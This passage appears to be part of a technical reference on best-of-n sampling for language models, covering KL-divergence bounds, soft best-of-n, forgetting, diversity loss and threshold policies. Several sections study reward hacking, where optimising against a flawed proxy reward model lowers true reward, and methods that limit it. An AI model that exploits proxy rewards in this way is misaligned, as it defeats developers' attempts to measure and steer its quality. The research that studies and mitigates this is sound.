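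HedgeTune can also set the temperature of soft best-of-n. In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except in the top 5% of scores, where it fell as the proxy rose. At n of about 50 and above, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

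The next experiments used small proxy reward models trained on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning n or the temperature recovered the peak true reward. In some runs, selecting by the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all.

Softening helps because it limits how far extra draws can move the policy. For scores between 0 and R and a temperature λ, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

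$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-R/\lambda}}.$$

The KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model never exceeds R/λ, however large n is. With R/λ = 2, for example, it stays within 2 nats. This limit is a drawback if the reward model is good, because more draws bring little further improvement.

### Correcting the scores

Other methods try to correct the scores before selection. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several reward models and calibrates the weight of each. The paper reports that selection then keeps its benefits and is more robust to reward hacking.

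*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's score. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the reference model. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, and its squared error is the penalty. This penalty applies to individual answers, whereas a limit on chi-squared divergence restrains the policy as a whole. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative in practice.

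The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the OASST reward model, and the penalty was trained only on GSM8K questions. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
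| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two benchmarks it works better without the reward model. Part of its success must therefore come from favouring typical answers rather than from correcting the reward model's scores. Format may explain some of this. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and lacked the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. A test on open-ended requests, where no fixed format marks a good answer, would show how much of the improvement remains.

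## What does the KL budget fail to capture, and what does best-of-n cost?

A small KL divergence only loosely limits behaviour that the reward does not measure. If the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, a trained model with the same KL divergence as best-of-8, 1.20 nats, could give it 11% of the time, while best-of-8 itself could give it at most eight times in a million. Best-of-n limits rare behaviour more tightly than its KL divergence alone does, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.

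### How common can a rare trait become?

Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt contain an insult. Best-of-8 can return an insult only if at least one of its eight draws contains one, which happens 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% of the time. In general, a trait that a share p of reference answers have can appear in at most

$$1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

of best-of-n's answers. This limit holds for any reward model, even one that gives insults the highest scores, and it holds on every prompt separately. It doesn't require a continuum of answers.

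A KL budget alone allows much more:

| Share of reference answers with the trait | Most under best-of-8 | Most under any policy with 1.20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 11% |

KL divergence allows such large increases because it depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. Making an answer 100,000 times as likely adds only 11.5 nats multiplied by the probability that the policy gives it. At this KL divergence, the optimal tilt by reward rank also limits density ratios to 9.1, but a trained model that misses the optimum has no such limit.

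The limit for best-of-n weakens as n grows. With 55 draws, a trait present in 1% of reference answers can reach 42%. The limit also does little to preserve common traits. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers about a medicine advise the reader to see a doctor, and that the reward model ranks all of them below the rest. Best-of-8 then gives this advice only if all eight draws contain it, which happens 0.4% of the time. Mroueh calculates the total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference model, which is the largest possible change in how often any trait appears. For n = 8 it is 65 percentage points, enough to take a trait from 26% of answers to 91%.

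Traits measured by a number, such as length, have a similar limit. Mroueh's square-root bound on average reward applies to any quantity with sub-Gaussian tails. If a quantity is normally distributed under the reference model, its average can move by at most 1.55 standard deviations at 1.20 nats. For example, if the lengths of reference answers were normally distributed around 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, a policy could raise the average to as much as 324. The budget prevents unlimited growth but still allows changes that any reader would notice. *ARES* (2025) uses the same kind of argument to treat a KL penalty as a budget for the length of a model's reasoning.

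### Two policies with the same KL divergence

Suppose the reference model uses bullet points in half of its answers, independently of their quality. One policy runs best-of-4 using only answers with bullet points, and another uses only answers without them. Both win 80% of the time and have a KL divergence of 0.636 + log 2 = 1.33 nats, but a user would tell them apart after a few questions. Ordinary best-of-9 has about the same KL divergence, 1.31 nats, but it wins 90% of the time and still uses bullet points in half of its answers.

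Gui and colleagues warn that policies with equal KL divergence can behave very differently, and they see an advantage in best-of-n because its KL divergence does not have to be estimated. Training against an estimate can also exploit the estimate's errors, keeping the measured KL divergence low while the true one grows. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a second stage of training to reduce the KL divergence that adds little reward while keeping the improvement from the first stage.

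Averaging over prompts hides further differences. A model could answer exactly like the reference model on 99% of prompts, have a KL divergence of 120 nats on the rest, and still average 1.20 nats. Best-of-8 can't do this, because its KL divergence is at most 1.20 nats on each prompt.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

People who limit KL divergence often hope to prevent forgetting, the loss of existing skills when a model learns a new task. The best evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained a small neural network on two image tasks, then trained it further on one and measured how much accuracy it lost on the other. In the task used for further training, the network had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with a digit. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so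 many different policies could solve the task.

Their best predictor was the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the usual formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Forward KL penalizes a policy for dropping answers that the reference model finds likely, as Lambert explains. The usual direction is reverse KL. Measured on the new task, forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, reverse KL 93%, and total variation 80%. Several measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

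Shenfeld and colleagues then chose the training labels that solved the new task with the least KL divergence. A network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the KL divergence deliberately.

The relationship was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the rest to noise in their estimates, and say they don't know why KL divergence on one task should predict forgetting of others, or whether it does so in the largest models.

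Two later comparisons found much less regularity. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. Some of their results show how misleading the number can be:

| Model and training | KL (nats) | Accuracy lost on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
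| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on its own correct answers to knowledge questions | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, fine-tuned on a larger model's answers to the same questions | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO on arithmetic puzzles | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The reinforcement-learning method GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. But of the two kinds of fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL divergence led to less forgetting in four of the six. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because the researchers estimated each KL divergence from 100 examples. Removing GRPO's KL penalty did not increase forgetting in most cases. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning protects old skills mainly because the model trains on its own current answers.

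Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained two language models on new documents and tested whether KL divergence on those documents predicted forgetting. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.51 for instruction following and from −0.40 to +0.54 for maths. Each correlation covers only a few training methods, so none is precise, but if KL divergence strongly predicted forgetting in general, the correlations should at least have had the same sign.

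A KL penalty was just as unreliable. Training on invented news articles lowered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths score from 37% to 24% without a penalty and only to 36% with one. The 7-billion-parameter version's score fell from 50% to 24% without a penalty and to 28% with one. A single KL figure doesn't show which skills will suffer. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the model's earlier post-training was a better guide, because ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that post-training had improved most, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.98.

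More KL divergence can even be useful. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models that moved further from the reference model during safety training, up to a threshold, stayed safer after later fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a link between forward KL and forgetting and derives further results from it. Those results are only as reliable as the link, which looks like a useful tendency with large exceptions.

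Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so the model forgets nothing. Someone can use best-of-n for advice on stains and switch it off for arithmetic, and the arithmetic will be as good as before. The evidence on forgetting matters for PPO, DPO and models trained to imitate best-of-n, which do change the weights. Two methods with the same win rate and KL divergence can therefore carry different risks on prompts outside the set used to measure them.

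### Does it predict a loss of diversity?

Best-of-n makes answers less varied. If an answer's probability is unrelated to its rank, two runs of best-of-n give the same answer n²/(2n − 1) times as often as two draws from the reference model, or 4.3 times as often for n = 8. If two draws from the reference model match once in 10,000 tries, two runs of best-of-8 match about once in 2,300. Answers with the same score keep their relative proportions, so best-of-n doesn't settle on one style when several score equally well.

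Trained models often settle on one kind of answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that training with a reverse KL penalty produced a single style of solution, while a forward KL penalty kept several. Dymetman attributes this collapse to reverse KL when the model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. Under reverse KL, such a model can do best by concentrating on a few answers that are almost certainly right, whereas forward KL would penalize it for abandoning the others.

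*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) disputes that changing the direction of the KL divergence is enough to prevent collapse. It argues that reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of both) all fail to do so, and that forward KL and Jensen-Shannon are especially vulnerable when rewards are large. The two positions are compatible if forward KL only delays collapse under moderate rewards.

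How well a KL penalty works also depends on the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several penalty strengths. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept a diversity score of 0.93, close to the initial model's 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the same penalty kept a score of only 0.10, and the model solved 21%. A rival method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, solved 82% there, although its solutions were even less varied. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise concludes from theory that a KL penalty preserves diversity but somewhat reduces training accuracy when the base model is reasonably capable, and that it can hold back a weak one.

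### Is best-of-n near-optimal under other divergences?

Reverse KL is an imperfect measure of side effects, so the table below evaluates best-of-n under different measures. Each column shows the highest win rate that any policy can reach without exceeding best-of-n's own value on that measure. Mroueh gives the best-of-n values needed for the calculation, such as n − 1 − log n for forward KL.

| n | Best-of-n | Reverse KL | Chi-squared | Largest density ratio | Forward KL |
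|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% |

Under chi-squared divergence, best-of-2 is exactly optimal. If g(u) is the density of a policy's ranks, its gain in win rate over 50% is

$$\int_0^1 \big(u-\tfrac12\big)\big(g(u)-1\big)\,du \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}}\;\sqrt{\int_0^1 (g(u)-1)^2\,du},$$

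by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The last integral is twice the chi-squared divergence as defined earlier. The two sides are equal only if g is a rising straight line, and the density of best-of-2 is the line 2u. For larger n, the optimal density is zero up to some rank and then rises in a straight line, and the highest win rate is 1 − 4(2n − 1)/(9n²). Best-of-n is never more than 0.71 percentage points below this, with the widest gap at n = 7. Its near-optimality therefore extends to chi-squared divergence.

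Best-of-n is close to optimal for a given KL divergence, but not under a limit on the largest density ratio. If no answer may become more than n times as likely as under the base model, the best policy is the threshold policy, which makes every answer in the top 1/n exactly n times as likely and drops the rest. It wins 1 − 1/(2n) of its comparisons with the base model, while best-of-n wins n/(n + 1). At n = 8 the difference is 4.9 percentage points, and for large n the threshold policy loses about half as often as best-of-n.

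So the ranking of the two methods reverses when the measure changes. Someone who mainly fears that a rare, harmful kind of answer will become common has a reason to prefer the threshold policy. With a ratio of 8, it can raise a trait from 1% to 8%, hardly more than the 7.7% possible under best-of-8, and it wins more often. But its reverse KL divergence is log 8, or 2.08 nats, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8.

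Best-of-8's win rate is more than ten points below the maximum available at the same forward KL divergence. Its forward KL divergence is 4.92 nats, because it almost never gives the low-ranked answers that make up much of the reference model's output. A policy that returned one of the very best answers 99.3% of the time and an ordinary reference answer otherwise would win 99.6% of the time, with no higher forward KL divergence.

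Forward KL may be a poor budget even if it predicts forgetting across ordinary training runs. A policy can satisfy it while mostly repeating a tiny set of answers, as long as it keeps a little probability on everything else. Few people would say that this policy preserves the reference model's behaviour, and reverse KL would penalize it heavily.

These differences shrink when the policy stays very close to the reference model, because chi-squared divergence and both directions of KL are then nearly equal and their frontiers nearly coincide. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also finds that the choice of divergence makes no significant practical difference at low KL. Best-of-2 is already far enough from the reference model for the choice to matter, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.17, a reverse KL of 0.19 nats and a forward KL of 0.31 nats.

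### The cost of each nat

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n implies that it needs about e^(KL+1) samples, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. The threshold policy needs e^KL samples on average, a little over a third as many.

| KL (nats) | Samples, best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Average samples, threshold policy | Win rate, threshold policy |
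|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 20 | 95.0% | 7 | 93.2% |
| 3 | about 55 | 98.2% | 20 | 97.5% |
| 5 | about 400 | 99.8% | 150 | 99.7% |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 99.998% | 22,000 | 99.998% |

Beirami and colleagues point out that the threshold policy raises reward more than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, but best-of-n has the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence. With 20 samples on average, the threshold policy wins 97.5% of the time at a KL divergence of 3.00 nats, while best-of-20 wins 95.2% of the time at 2.05 nats. They leave open which method best balances computation, reward and KL divergence, and suggest that the best method might combine the two.

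We can also estimate the threshold policy's KL divergence from the number of samples it draws, without computing the probability of any answer. If the policy accepts its M-th draw, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), and Beirami and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate equals the true KL divergence. If the policy accepts the fifth draw, for example, the estimate is 2.08 nats.

The threshold policy is harder to use in practice than best-of-n because it needs a suitable threshold for each prompt and its waiting time varies. About one request in twenty takes more than three times the average number of draws. Best-of-n always takes the same number of draws and can generate them all at once.

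Two methods can also reduce the sampling that best-of-n does for each request. According to Beirami and colleagues, the blockwise version, which chooses among short continuations instead of whole answers, generally reaches a similar trade-off with an n ten times smaller. Training a model to imitate best-of-n moves the extra sampling to before the model goes into use. For their dialogue experiment, Gui and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 106,754 prompts, about 854,000 in all. Best-of-8 generates seven more answers per request than the imitation model, so the imitation model would offset those 854,000 samples after about 122,000 requests, not counting the computation for the training itself.

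### When win rate stops being informative

Going from a KL divergence of 3 nats (best-of-55) to 5 (best-of-400) takes about seven times as many samples and raises the win rate against the reference model by only 1.5 percentage points, because both policies beat that model almost every time. This small gain can hide a large improvement, since best-of-400 beats best-of-55 in 400/455, or 88%, of direct comparisons.

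Judge errors make the problem worse. If the judge picks the worse answer in 20% of comparisons, the two policies win 79.9% and 78.9% of the time against the reference model. The stronger policy still wins 73% of the time against the other.

This makes the frontier less informative about heavily trained models. One policy in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had a KL divergence of 19 nats, which best-of-n could match only with nearly 500 million samples. At that KL divergence the frontier is practically at 100%, so a win rate of 99% would be close to optimal even if the policy could have reached it with far less KL divergence. Comparing such models requires a stronger opponent, but then the one-point guarantee for best-of-n no longer applies.
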